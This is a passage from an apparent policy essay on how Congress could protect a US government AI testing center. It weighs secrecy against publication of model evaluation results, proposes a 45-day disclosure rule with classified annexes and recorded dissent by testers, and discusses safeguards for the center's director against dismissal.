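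These protections could also be added to a Senate bill. Maria Cantwell and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, and it would also put CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and will probably chair it from January.

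### The case for secrecy

The officials who stopped CAISI's reports had a serious argument that the reports could point criminals to the most useful model. That risk is greatest just after a launch, before hospitals and power companies have repaired the flaws that a new model can find. A developer can change a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

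Test methods can be even more sensitive than results. If the NSA contributed a test based on an attack it had watched a foreign service carry out, publishing the test could reveal what the agency had seen. Someone who collects enough harmless-looking summaries can also work out what the testers check for and what they miss.

If CAISI published a summary for every model except one, attackers would guess that the missing model was dangerous. Withholding only the dangerous findings therefore gives less protection than it seems to, and a complete ban on publication avoids the problem.

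But a complete ban also hurts defenders. A hospital's security staff cannot prepare for an attack they have not heard about, and most have no security clearance. Attackers can often get similar information from developers' published safety documents. A ban also hides mistakes, such as a test that wrongly cleared a model. The hardest problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether officials withheld a report because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Officials may usually be honest about this, but someone outside the chain of command has to be able to check.

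### A release rule for dangerous findings

Computer security already has a compromise of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Pentagon-sponsored Software Engineering Institute, ordinarily publishes after 45 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw.

Congress could set a similar deadline for CAISI. CAISI would send its full results immediately to the developer and to the officials deciding what to do about the model. It would publish a short summary after 45 days or on launch day, whichever came later. If CAISI sent its results on 1 March and the developer launched the model on 20 March, the summary would be due on 15 April. If the launch slipped to 1 May, the summary would be due then.

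The summary would give the model's name and version, the fields CAISI tested, a broad result for each, and whether the safeguards were on. It would also list what CAISI could not test. Prompts, attack steps and exact thresholds would go into a classified annex. The company would have a week to identify trade secrets and point out errors. CAISI would publish the company's reply, but the company could not veto the conclusion.

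| Document | Who receives it | When | Who can remove material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full results and classified annex | Officials deciding on the model, and cleared committee staff in Congress | When testing ends | Nobody outside CAISI |
| Public summary | Everyone | After 45 days, or at launch if later | Security reviewers and the developer, for dangerous detail and trade secrets only |
| Notice that an official has withheld a summary | Committees in Congress | Within a week of the decision | Nobody |
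| Dissent by a tester | The same readers as the document it disputes | With that document | Security reviewers, for dangerous detail only |

Sometimes even the conclusion would be too dangerous to publish. A named official outside Commerce, such as the Director of National Intelligence, could then withhold the summary for 90 days at a time. Any official might misuse this power, so he would have to sign the reasons for each use and send them to Congress, where members could question him in a closed hearing.

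Attackers would still notice a missing summary. Officials could make its absence less informative by delaying a few harmless summaries at random and telling Congress which ones. If they delayed one harmless summary for every dangerous one, only half of the missing summaries would be dangerous. But some buyers would wait three months for a result that nobody needed to hide.

The recorded dissent would matter most if the director gave in to pressure. A tester who thought a summary was misleading could attach a page explaining why, and superiors could respond to it but not delete it. Testers should have the same right when a department issues its own statement about CAISI's results. Under a similar rule at NOAA, the Birmingham forecasters could have recorded their objection before the agency released its statement. Some testers would use the right to reopen minor disputes, but a one-page limit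 would keep those manageable.

### Protecting the director

No safeguard can guarantee the director's job, especially since 2026, when the Supreme Court strengthened the President's power to dismiss officials. But Congress can discourage a dismissal and limit the damage it does. Some of the usual safeguards would also make a vacancy more likely, a serious drawback for a body with so little time to test each model.

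| Safeguard | Main benefit | Risk of a vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical qualifications | Rules out a loyalist who cannot judge the tests | Moderate, because few experts accept government pay |
| Fixed term | Lets the director expect to outlast a Secretary | Low, if the director can stay until a successor arrives |
| Senate confirmation | Makes it harder to install a weak replacement | High |
| Written reasons for dismissal | Lets others check the President's explanation | Low |
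| Limits on acting and dual-role heads | Stops a superior from running CAISI indefinitely | High, unless a deputy takes over automatically |

Congress could require the director to have experience in testing AI or in a similarly technical field. It should not bar people who have worked for AI developers, because that would exclude many of the best candidates, including Burns. Requiring the director to sell shares in AI companies and stay out of tests of a former employer's models would address the conflict of interest more precisely.

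Senate confirmation helped the Bureau of Labor Statistics by making it harder for Trump to install Antoni, but it was slow. Trump announced Matsumoto's nomination on 30 January 2026, and the Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on 7 August (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Confirmation might also weaken the legal argument for protecting CAISI's director, which relies on the director being a lower-ranking officer appointed by a department head. Appointment by the Secretary, with strict qualifications, looks like the better choice for CAISI.

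A duty to explain a dismissal imposes little burden but offers weak protection. The law on inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, requires the President to give Congress detailed reasons 30 days before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could then give notice and dismiss them again. The duty works better when a President obeys it, because others can test his reasons. When Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, he gave his reason at once, and economists could explain why it was wrong.

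The Vacancies Act generally limits acting officials to 210 days, but it applies only to posts that need Senate confirmation. The CAISI director's post does not, so the act does not stop Raman from leading both bodies indefinitely. Congress could bar the director's superiors from also holding the post and have a career deputy take over as soon as it fell vacant. The deputy should also have the power to sign and publish reports, so that an unwelcome finding could still be released if a Secretary dismissed the director to stop it.
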